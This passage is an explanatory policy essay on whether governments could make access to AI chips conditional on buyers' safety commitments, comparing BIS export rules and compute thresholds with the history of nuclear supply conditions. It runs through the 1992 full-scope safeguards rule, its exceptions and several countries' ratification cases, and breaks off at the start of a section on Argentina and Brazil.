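# Conditioning access to AI chips and compute on recipients' safety commitments

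## What a condition of supply is, and what it could ask of AI chip buyers

A condition of supply is something that a buyer, or the buyer's government, must accept before an exporter may sell to the buyer. Countries that export nuclear reactors and fuel have attached such conditions to their sales since the 1970s, and some proposals would attach them to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI. One question is whether a government may deny chips to a foreign buyer unless the buyer tests its most powerful models and lets inspectors check.

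Refusing a sale is simpler than setting conditions on one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG FAQ*, a public guide from the association of the main nuclear exporters, treats export decisions as the right of each national government, in nuclear trade and in every other field. It is much less clear what a chip exporter could usefully ask of a buyer, and how it could check whether the buyer was complying once the chips were on the buyer's premises. Nuclear exporters have decades of experience with both problems.

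### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep this promise. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted only ten states that have not committed, by this treaty or a regional one, to remain without nuclear weapons, including the five recognised nuclear powers.

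The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the plant's layout and monitor it with cameras and seals. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the IAEA then compares these findings with the state's declarations and information from other sources before drawing a conclusion. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

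An audit of declared sites can miss a secret one. Baker found that the older safeguards repeatedly missed them, especially before the 1990s, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. The IAEA has since gained wider rights to visit suspect sites in states that sign the Additional Protocol, and Baker knew of no major failure where that agreement applied.

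The treaty also puts duties on members that export. The Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers formed in 1971, later set three conditions of supply: the buyer must promise not to use the goods in a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same terms if it re-exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed in 1975 and now has 48 participating governments, built on these. Its buyers must also protect the goods physically and get the supplier's permission before passing them to a third country (retransfer consent). Since 1992 the group has asked for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. The two groups' conditions don't legally bind the suppliers. Each government applies them through its own export licensing, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group doesn't make collective decisions on individual sales.

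### Export licences, and why governments can control AI chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The most important licensing office for AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect refusal, while under "case-by-case review" BIS weighs each application on its merits. A government can therefore create a condition of supply by offering case-by-case review only to applications that come with certain promises.

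To decide which chips need a licence, BIS measures their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because chip makers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits that the chip uses for each number in the calculation.

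Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, does 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 2025 text controls data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The text also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough computing power for their area.

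TPP can be summed across chips, so BIS can set thresholds for whole data centers as well as single processors. But it is a rough measure. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) points out that TPP treats four-bit and eight-bit arithmetic as equivalent, although most developers had little use for four-bit arithmetic in training at the time. Nvidia's newer GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 when calculated from its four-bit speed and 40,000 from its eight-bit speed.

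A threshold is useful only if a government can find the goods that cross it. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare, and Baker notes that the radiation they give off makes them unusually easy to track. AI chips give off nothing distinctive, and there are millions of them. IFP, a Washington think tank whose analysis argues for keeping US computing power well ahead of China's, estimated that buyers would have installed about 3.6 million H100s and closely related chips by the end of 2025.

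AI chips are controllable because so few companies can produce them. In December 2025, by IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips ran mainly on the generation of Nvidia designs that includes the H100. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes that generation and its successor. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, but IFP estimated China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and expected 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

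That estimate assumes that the United States and its allies keep their controls on chipmaking equipment. Washington can set terms for Nvidia's customers by itself, but its leverage comes from chip scarcity, which depends on the Netherlands and other allies maintaining those controls.

### Three distinctions between conditions

Conditions of supply differ in how much of the buyer's activity they cover. An item-specific condition covers only the goods supplied and what the buyer makes with them, while a full-scope condition covers all the recipient state's activity of that kind, whoever supplied the goods. The IAEA's item-specific safeguards agreements cover only the material and facilities they list, and its comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the 1992 rule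 requires safeguards on both current and future activities.

The chip rules so far are mostly item-specific. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, with conditions on the chips in each application and the customer receiving them. The closest to a wider condition was in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded. It required companies with one type of blanket authorisation to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That condition covered a company's whole stock of controlled chips, but not a state's whole AI sector.

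Under an item-specific condition, a buyer could test every model it trains on American chips and still train an untested one on Huawei's. A full-scope condition would prevent this, but the buyer's government would have to open up computing that the exporter never supplied. It would also be awkward for the exporting state, which would have to say whether its own AI companies accept the rules it asks of others. Under nuclear safeguards, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own facilities to offer for inspection.

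Conditions also differ in purpose. A diversion condition is meant to stop goods reaching a forbidden user, place or military use, while a conduct condition governs how the recipient develops and deploys AI. Nuclear safeguards are aimed at diversion. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, sets them up for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that states meet their obligations, with a view to keeping nuclear energy out of weapons. Running a reactor badly does not breach safeguards if all its fuel is accounted for.

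The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, contains a typical diversion condition, which requires the customer in China to screen its own clients so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely. A conduct condition would look more like a rule that Baker offers, without endorsing it, as an example of what states might want: developers must stop training a large model if its offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence on whether suppliers can make buyers accept inspection, but much weaker evidence on whether they can make buyers use carefully what they legitimately own.

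Conditions also differ in when they are checked. Before a nuclear sale, the importing government gives a formal assurance of peaceful use, and after delivery IAEA inspectors make repeated visits. The January 2026 chip rule requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample of each shipment before export, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. A rule that BIS released in November 2026 applies after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center that already holds covered chips needs new authorisation if it starts providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. By the formula above, that is about 758 H100s.

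Checking after delivery is harder in law as well as in practice. The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of what BIS may regulate under it. The law firm notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and that BIS had supported a bill to add this authority, apparently because it thought a bill was needed. A condition on how a buyer tests its models would be even further from the act of exporting. BIS might find it easier to require a promise about testing before it grants a licence than to regulate testing directly afterwards, but someone would still need to check that the buyer kept the promise.

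### What a safety commitment could contain

Five kinds of commitment seem the most likely candidates, and they differ greatly in how much an exporter could learn from the chips themselves.

- Limits on training runs. A buyer could agree not to train a model above a certain size, or to seek approval first. This is the commitment that chips reveal best, because the number of chips and the hours they run put a ceiling on the computation.
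- Model evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model can, for instance, help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A chip handles a test question much like any other, so usage data would not show whether a developer ran the tests, and still less whether the tests were any good. The exporter would need the results, or access to the model.
- Incident reports, in which a developer informs a government of thefts, accidents or serious misuse. The chips hold no record of most such events. Leaks, victims and whistleblowers are likelier sources for an incident that a developer has hidden.
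- Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Security here is mostly a matter of staff access, networks and software, which an auditor has to examine on site.
- Inspections. These are a way of checking the other commitments, though a buyer would have to agree to them separately. Data on where chips are and how hard they are working could at least point inspectors to the right building.

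Training limits stand apart because an exporter can sometimes check them by counting chips. The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). At the H100's peak eight-bit speed, 10,000 of the chips would need about 58 days for that, and 758 would need more than two years. Both figures are minimums, because real training runs fall short of peak speed. An exporter that knows how many chips a buyer has, and is confident the buyer has no others, can rule out a run of that size within a few months if the cluster is small enough, without seeing any of the buyer's code.

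However, a chip count does not show whether the chips are used for training or for answering users' requests, and it leaves out computing power that the buyer rents or produces domestically. A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive over time as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so Baker suggests updating any such threshold.

Mechanisms built into the chips might reveal more. In 2023, Baker pointed to early technical work suggesting that they could verify rules about large training runs without exposing the developer's secrets, though the methods needed more research. Inspectors would still have to visit data centers to confirm that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker thought the direct costs of those visits could be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections, if the rules covered only computation-heavy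 AI development in data centers. But Baker was writing about treaties that states join by choice. A buyer that accepted inspections only to get the chips would have more reason to show inspectors as little as it could.

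## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule

Nuclear exporters took from 1975 to 1992 to agree that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection before they would sell it a reactor or fuel. Until then, their common rule required inspection of only the goods they supplied.

### Safeguards on the goods supplied

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to produce or process such material, but the article does not define that equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting states, eventually fifteen, began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the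 buyer's country.

The Zangger Committee's three conditions of supply were narrow. According to the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026), they were aimed at states outside the treaty, since members had already promised safeguards on all their nuclear material. An outside buyer had to accept safeguards on the goods and on any nuclear material that passed through the plant that received them, but it could keep other reactors uninspected.

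On 18 May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British government archives, Stewart (2025) notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. Safeguards on that reactor alone would have covered the plutonium, so the test was a stronger argument for inspecting supplied goods than for inspecting everything a buyer had.

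The United States nevertheless wanted to go further. It invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks in London in 1975, and these became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A new forum was necessary because France had stayed out of the treaty and would not accept export rules tied to it. Britain, Canada and the United States mainly wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. By September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported this and that two more would agree if France did.

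France opposed making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. It regarded a link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and it wanted common rules only so that no supplier could win orders by demanding weaker safeguards. It also feared a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western system for restricting exports to the Soviet bloc, in which each member could veto another's sales. Britain explored an alternative that officials called "contamination", under which any plant that safeguarded material passed through would also come under safeguards. Officials hoped that France would dislike this as much as the original proposal and accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only for buyers of the most sensitive equipment. Instead, in November 1975, France accepted guidelines that left out the full-scope condition.

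The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. Under paragraph 4, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), suppliers should transfer listed items "only when covered by IAEA safeguards". Four governments attached letters favoring a stricter condition, that recipients have all their nuclear activity under safeguards. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would supply only states that met this condition, East Germany promised to advocate it, and the Soviet Union promised to keep working for an agreement on it.

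The guidelines did reach beyond the supplied goods in one area. A buyer of plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel) also had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992) gives that period as at least twenty years, during which suppliers presume that every such plant uses the transferred technology, even if the buyer claims to have designed it itself.

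The full group did not meet for more than thirteen years after September 1977. France opposed further meetings, mainly because developing countries already suspected the suppliers of colluding against them. The Carter administration, which cared most about reprocessing, moved its effort to a separate international study. According to Stewart, the governments chose to pause the group rather than let it work on problems that France's refusal did not block.

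Pakistan benefited because nuclear export lists did not cover dual-use goods. As early as 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary industrial uses, for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain had no group to take the matter to, so it approached other manufacturing countries one by one, and the resulting controls were slow and uneven.

### Why the suppliers agreed in 1992

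By 1990 several suppliers already required full-scope safeguards on their own, the United States under a 1978 law. Other exporters could still sell on easier terms. At the treaty's review conference in 1990, a committee recommended that all suppliers require full-scope safeguards. The group reconvened in The Hague in March 1991. In the same year, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War, and France announced that it would join the treaty.

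Stewart regards France's decision to join the treaty as central. It meant that every member of the group was or would soon be a party, so the new condition would not disturb trade among them. British officials recorded after the 1992 meeting that most members already had some version of the policy, though the terms varied and implementation had been "patchy". The suppliers were mostly harmonising existing policies and gave up little by doing so.

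Iraq is an odd justification for the rule. It belonged to the treaty and was required to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so a full-scope condition would not have disqualified it as a buyer. The group addressed the Iraqi case with a second set of guidelines, also agreed in 1992, for dual-use goods. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), links those guidelines to a treaty member that had used uncontrolled dual-use imports to build items on the trigger list.

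The members adopted the full-scope condition in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Until 1995 it stood in a separate document, the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), while the guidelines kept their 1978 wording. It has been in the guidelines since then. Under paragraph 4(a), as printed in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000), a non-nuclear-weapon state qualifies only if it has an IAEA agreement in force for safeguards on "all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities". Source material is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium.

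### What changed for a buyer

Before 1992, a supplier following the guidelines would ask the government of a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for assurances on peaceful use, physical protection and re-export if the state wanted to import a power reactor. The state would then conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium formed in that fuel. The agreement didn't have to cover the state's other facilities.

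Since 1992 the same state must first bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force, not just sign one or promise to negotiate. The state must then declare the nuclear material in all its plants, including those built without foreign help, and accept inspectors there. New facilities come under the agreement automatically. The supplier's government can license the reactor only after the state has taken these steps, and the older assurances still apply.

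The rule changed almost nothing for treaty members that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements. It targeted the few states that had kept part of their nuclear activity closed to inspectors, above all India, Pakistan and Israel.

Paragraph 4(a) depends on whether an agreement is in force, not on how well the buyer complies with it. The group later added two provisions to address this. Since 1994 a supplier has had to be satisfied that a transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever agreements the buyer has. In 2005 the group adopted a procedure for individual suppliers to suspend transfers to states in breach of their safeguards agreements.

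### The substitution problem

The best technical argument for a full-scope condition is that uranium is interchangeable, so a state's imports can help it make bombs even if inspectors account for every kilogram of them.

The following figures are invented. A state mines 100 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Its power reactors need 80 tonnes. The remaining 20 are left for an uninspected reactor that makes plutonium for weapons and could use 100 tonnes. A foreign supplier then offers 80 tonnes a year for the power reactors.

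| Tonnes of uranium a year | No imports | Imports, item-specific safeguards | Imports, full-scope safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported, for power reactors | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Domestic, for power reactors | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic, left over | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Available for weapons | 20 | 100 | 0 |

Under the item-specific condition, the state breaks no promise because all the imported uranium stays in the inspected reactors, yet the weapons reactor gets five times as much fuel. If each tonne yields 0.8 kilograms of plutonium and each bomb takes 8 kilograms, output rises from two bombs' worth a year to ten. Under full-scope safeguards, the leftover domestic uranium is also subject to inspection, so the state can't send it to a weapons reactor without breaching its agreement or hiding the material.

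The size of the effect depends on whether uranium is scarce. Let D be the state's domestic output, C the need of its civilian reactors, I the imports for those reactors (no more than C), and K the most that the weapons reactor can use. If D is at least C, the uranium available for weapons is

min(K, D − C + I).

If the state mined 200 tonnes instead of 100, the weapons reactor could get the 100 tonnes it needs without imports, so foreign uranium would make no difference to it. Imports matter when the weapons programme is short of fuel, but they cannot raise its supply above what the state itself produces.

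Britain's contamination scheme would have solved only part of the problem, because it followed imported material from plant to plant and did not cover domestic uranium that never came into contact with an import. A state could have satisfied it by keeping two separate sets of facilities.

The same reasoning applies to computing. A Chinese company could move its ordinary work to inspected American chips and use the Huawei chips this frees for a model that nobody tests. The number of freed chips can't exceed China's own stock, which is small by IFP's estimates of Chinese output, but that limit may not be enough. Even one percent of a few million H100-class chips is tens of thousands, which at peak speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few months. A condition on conduct that covers only the supplied chips could therefore leave room for the kind of training run it was meant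 to govern.

### Three ways around the rule

The Warsaw statement contained two exceptions, and the group created a third in 2008.

The safety exception, in paragraph 4(b), lets a supplier sell to a state without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases when the transfer is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". Those facilities must be under safeguards, and the supplier should inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them. Russia relied on this clause in 2001 to send low-enriched uranium fuel to India's reactors at Tarapur, which had lost their American fuel supply after the 1978 US law. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) reports that the sale was criticized for undermining the full-scope condition. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, other members thought Russia had given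 too little evidence that safety was at risk. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a reactor that runs out of fuel can normally shut down. If a fuel shortage counted as a safety problem, the exception would cover almost any operating reactor.

The second exception, in paragraph 4(c), covers agreements and contracts that suppliers drew up on or before 3 April 1992. For a government that adopted the guidelines later, the cut-off is the date it adopted them. When China joined in 2004, it reportedly declared that its supply of two power reactors to Pakistan's Chashma site predated its membership. In 2010 it announced two more reactors for Pakistan and maintained that they were also exempt. According to Reitmann, other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. Russia had met the same objection over sales to India, where critics described the older agreement as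 a framework for cooperation with no concrete supply commitment.

The rule's wording made such claims easy. Paragraph 4(c) exempts "agreements or contracts" without defining how specific an agreement has to be, setting an expiry date or requiring members to list the deals they regard as exempt. Paragraph 4(d) still requires safeguards on the goods supplied under these deals and asks suppliers to work towards applying the full condition as early as possible, but it sets no deadline. A chip exporter that tightens its conditions while large orders are outstanding will need some exemption for existing contracts. The Chashma case suggests limiting that exemption to named contracts and stated quantities.

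The third exception was for India alone. The United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation in July 2005, and in September 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope condition at the United States' initiative. Suppliers may now sell to Indian sites that are under IAEA safeguards even though other Indian sites are not. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, let the IAEA verify activities at the civilian ones, conclude an Additional Protocol, follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

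Supporters could point out that India already had nuclear weapons and had not accepted full-scope safeguards in the sixteen years since the rule. If India was never going to accept them, refusing to trade led to no additional inspections. The exemption brought more Indian plants under safeguards and committed India, a potential nuclear exporter, to the suppliers' rules.

Opponents could reply that other states had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for civilian technology, which India could now get while keeping its weapons. Pakistan has long complained that India gets special treatment. Reitmann also reports criticism that India's civilian and military facilities are still not fully separate and that nuclear material passes between them.

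The substitution problem also applies to India, since the exemption returns it to something close to the item-specific condition of 1978. How much substitution helped India's weapons programme depends on how short of uranium its military reactors were before 2008.

I think the disagreement is mostly about what the full-scope condition was for. If it was meant to get inspectors into as many Indian plants as possible, a partial deal was better than none. But if it was meant to show every other state that there was one standard of supply, the exemption did harm even if India kept all its promises. Two years later China announced the additional Chashma reactors, although it justified them by the contract clause and not by the Indian precedent.

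The group has not agreed since then on whether India should join. Some governments argue that India's membership would strengthen the regime. Others answer that India already follows the guidelines, that another member would make consensus harder, and that a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty does not belong in the group. Pakistan also wants to join and has met similar objections, along with criticism of its record on the spread of nuclear technology.

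### The Additional Protocol

In 1997, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, with its wider inspection rights. The suppliers could then have made the protocol a condition of supply alongside the comprehensive agreement. In 2000 the group encouraged states to conclude one. In a 2005 public statement it acknowledged that members were discussing a requirement, and in 2006 they adopted an approach to further discussions. By August 2021, when Bowen reviewed the question, they had still not agreed to require the protocol.

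Some of the opposition comes from inside the group. Brazil and Argentina are members with operating reactors, and neither had signed a protocol by 2021. Belarus had signed one but not brought it into force. An immediate requirement would have barred all three from importing fuel and parts until they complied, and compliance has taken some countries years. China was also selling reactors to Pakistan, which had no protocol.

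Brazil has objected that the protocol is an unnecessary burden while the nuclear powers do too little to disarm. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report a related legal argument from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states. The movement argues that the treaty requires only full-scope safeguards, and that suppliers may not use a stricter reading to limit the right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV. The United States has answered that Article IV gives no unconditional right to receive technology, and that a supplier may judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. Chip buyers have no comparable treaty clause to cite, so exporters have more freedom to set conditions, but no wider agreement obliges buyers to accept inspection.

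In 2011 the group reached a limited compromise on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 1978 its guidelines had asked members only to "exercise restraint" in these exports. After it emerged in the early 2000s that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had passed enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya, members set out to replace "restraint" with specific criteria. A buyer must now belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, follow the group's guidelines, accept permanent safeguards on the plant and commit to IAEA safety standards.

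A buyer must also have a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. As a compromise, until it has a protocol, it may instead rely on a regional system for accounting for nuclear material that the IAEA's board has approved. Only two such systems existed in 2011, Euratom's and the joint system of Brazil and Argentina. Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members all have the protocol anyway. The alternative therefore kept Brazil and Argentina eligible without a protocol, but it did not help Belarus, which had no such system. Critics complained that it treated the regional system as equivalent to the protocol, and that other states might set up their own systems to qualify.

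Bowen suggests applying this formula to the general condition of supply, or exempting existing contracts, or announcing a requirement several years ahead so that states have time to comply. He proposed 1 January 2025 or 2027 as possible starting dates. The 2025 date passed without a general requirement.

### What consensus costs

The guidelines require unanimous consent for any change, so the members that a tighter rule would affect most can veto it. France used its veto to block the full-scope condition in the 1970s, and holdouts on the Additional Protocol have since used theirs in much the same way.

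All 48 member governments must agree to tighten the rule, but any one of them can interpret its existing exceptions broadly. Each government licenses its own exports, and the group has no body that decides whether a contract predates 1992. When Russia and China claimed the exceptions, other members could criticise the sales but had no procedure for stopping them.

On the other hand, unanimity makes the rule hard to repeal. Unanimity also helped persuade exporters to accept the rule, since a government that gives up sales wants to know that its competitors will not take them. Members share notices of refused exports so that a buyer turned down in one country cannot quietly try another. A member considering a sale that another member has refused should first consult that member. According to Reitmann, this exchange of information has shrunk as relations between members have worsened, and governments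 are reluctant to give sensitive information to rivals.

A state that controls most of the supply can set conditions without negotiating with other suppliers. The United States did so in 1978, and India later bought its Tarapur fuel from Russia. The United States could do the same with advanced chips for now, but it would need a suppliers' group if other countries began to sell comparable ones.

### The rule in 2026

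The full-scope condition is still the group's uniform standard for supplying trigger-list goods to non-nuclear-weapon states, according to the updated account the group sent to the IAEA in April 2026. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the condition for new supply arrangements in 1995, so it has the support of many importing states as well as exporters.

Some of those importers still object to how the group works. Developing states have called it a cartel, and China, itself a member, has sponsored United Nations resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses that passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The group replies that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Reitmann adds that a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. Refusal figures can't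 settle the dispute, because they leave out buyers who expected to be refused and never applied.

The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, kept its narrower conditions. Under the conditions in its paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, a buyer outside the treaty still needs safeguards only on the goods supplied and the nuclear material connected with them. China and Russia belong to both groups, so each has also accepted the Suppliers Group's wider rule, subject to its own reading of the exceptions.

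## Whether nuclear supply conditions brought holdout states into safeguards

Most of the states that accepted full-scope safeguards under supplier pressure did so before the 1992 rule existed, when the pressure came from individual exporters, beginning with Canada in 1974. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had 130 members in 1985 and 141 at the start of 1990 (Muller 1990, *Prospects for the fourth review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*), so most states joined while some exporters still sold to outsiders on easier terms. The evidence on whether supply conditions can change a buyer's mind comes from the few states that held out.

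### Italy, Japan and South Korea

In early 1974 Italy, Japan and South Korea had all signed the treaty, but none had ratified it, so none yet had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The United States was not pushing them. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered his government not to press other countries to ratify.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed American and Canadian policy. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses declassified diplomatic papers, most of them American, to reconstruct what followed. In Italy and Japan, the test at first strengthened officials and politicians who wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. But it also alarmed Washington and embarrassed Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium. By the end of 1974, the Canadian government had decided to make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

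Italy wanted Canadian uranium, American enriched fuel and American credit. After the oil embargo of October 1973, its state power company asked the US government to help finance four nuclear power stations. Two senior officials in the Foreign Ministry, Roberto Gaja and Roberto Ducci, hoped to delay or avoid ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 Ducci saw no sign that American deliveries depended on ratification, and he pointed out that the United States also supplied countries outside the treaty.

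American officials hinted at consequences if Italy stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1975 Fred Ikle, who ran the US arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might obstruct nuclear cooperation and credit. The Canadians were more direct when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome that March, saying they would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after it had ratified the treaty.

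Italy tried to get around the condition. Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, had negotiated a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1973 that applied only to treaty members. Italy asked for a waiver that would let it come under the agreement, and so satisfy its suppliers' demands for inspection, without ratifying the treaty. It was told that the agreement would not take effect until every state concerned had joined the treaty.

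Italy ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that Italy's uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT". This is better evidence than a speech would be, because Moro was explaining the decision to his own diplomat. Still, West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg ratified on the same day, and Italy might have followed its neighbours eventually. O'Mahoney makes the more modest claim that the pressure brought the matter to the attention of ministers, who overruled Gaja and Ducci, though the two never changed their minds.

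Some historians also credit American pressure with several other European ratifications. O'Mahoney disagrees, because the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test.

Japan's main concern was fuel for its civilian reactors, and at first American conduct suggested that the supply did not depend on ratification. In January 1972 Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan could take its time ratifying, which would keep potential enemies worried. His adviser Henry Kissinger repeated the message in 1973. In June 1974 the United States announced plans to supply reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents of the treaty cited those plans as proof that Japan could stay out and still buy fuel.

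The United States reversed course on both points. It had asked Egypt and Israel to accept safeguards on the supplied reactors, and now asked for safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, let Japan know in February 1975 that he wanted it to ratify the treaty as soon as possible, and by September he was saying that ratification would make American nuclear exports easier. By early 1976 the suppliers' meetings in London had helped convince Japanese industry that future supplies depended on ratification. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

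The United States never told Japan that it would cut off supplies. Japan was also negotiating inspection terms with the IAEA during these years, and Sato had said in 1972 that inspections were the only obstacle to ratification. Progress in those talks may therefore explain some of the timing. The dispute over Egypt and Israel is the most instructive part of the case because it shows that buyers judged a supplier's seriousness by the terms it gave other buyers.

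South Korea wanted a Canadian power reactor and a research reactor. It was also pursuing nuclear weapons, and in late 1973 it had adopted a plan to be able to build them within a decade. The dates make this the easiest of the three decisions to explain:

- 19 December 1974: the Canadian cabinet makes ratification a precondition of the power reactor sale.
- 6 January 1975: Canada's foreign minister informs his South Korean counterpart by letter.
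- 23 January: South Korean ministers recommend accepting the condition.
- 26 February: a Canadian diplomat learns in confidence that President Park Chung Hee has decided to ratify.
- 7 March: a US senator introduces a resolution to defer a loan for a different South Korean reactor.
- 23 April: South Korea ratifies.

Park had already decided to ratify before the American loan threat, which earlier scholars credited because ratification followed it within weeks. However, O'Mahoney notes that, according to another historian, the South Korean government believed American worries lay behind Canada's letter.

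South Korea continued its weapons programme after ratification, until American threats and a lack of technical progress led Park's government to cancel it in December 1976. Canada's condition made South Korea accept inspectors, but it took other pressure to make the government give up seeking nuclear weapons.

O'Mahoney attributes the difference between the two suppliers to the United States having many more alliance interests at stake with these governments. Canada had less leverage over most buyers but was more willing to use it.

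### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought legitimised the weapons of five states and imposed inspections on everyone else. They did accept safeguards on plants they built with foreign help, which was normally enough to qualify them as buyers under the suppliers' item-specific guidelines of 1978.

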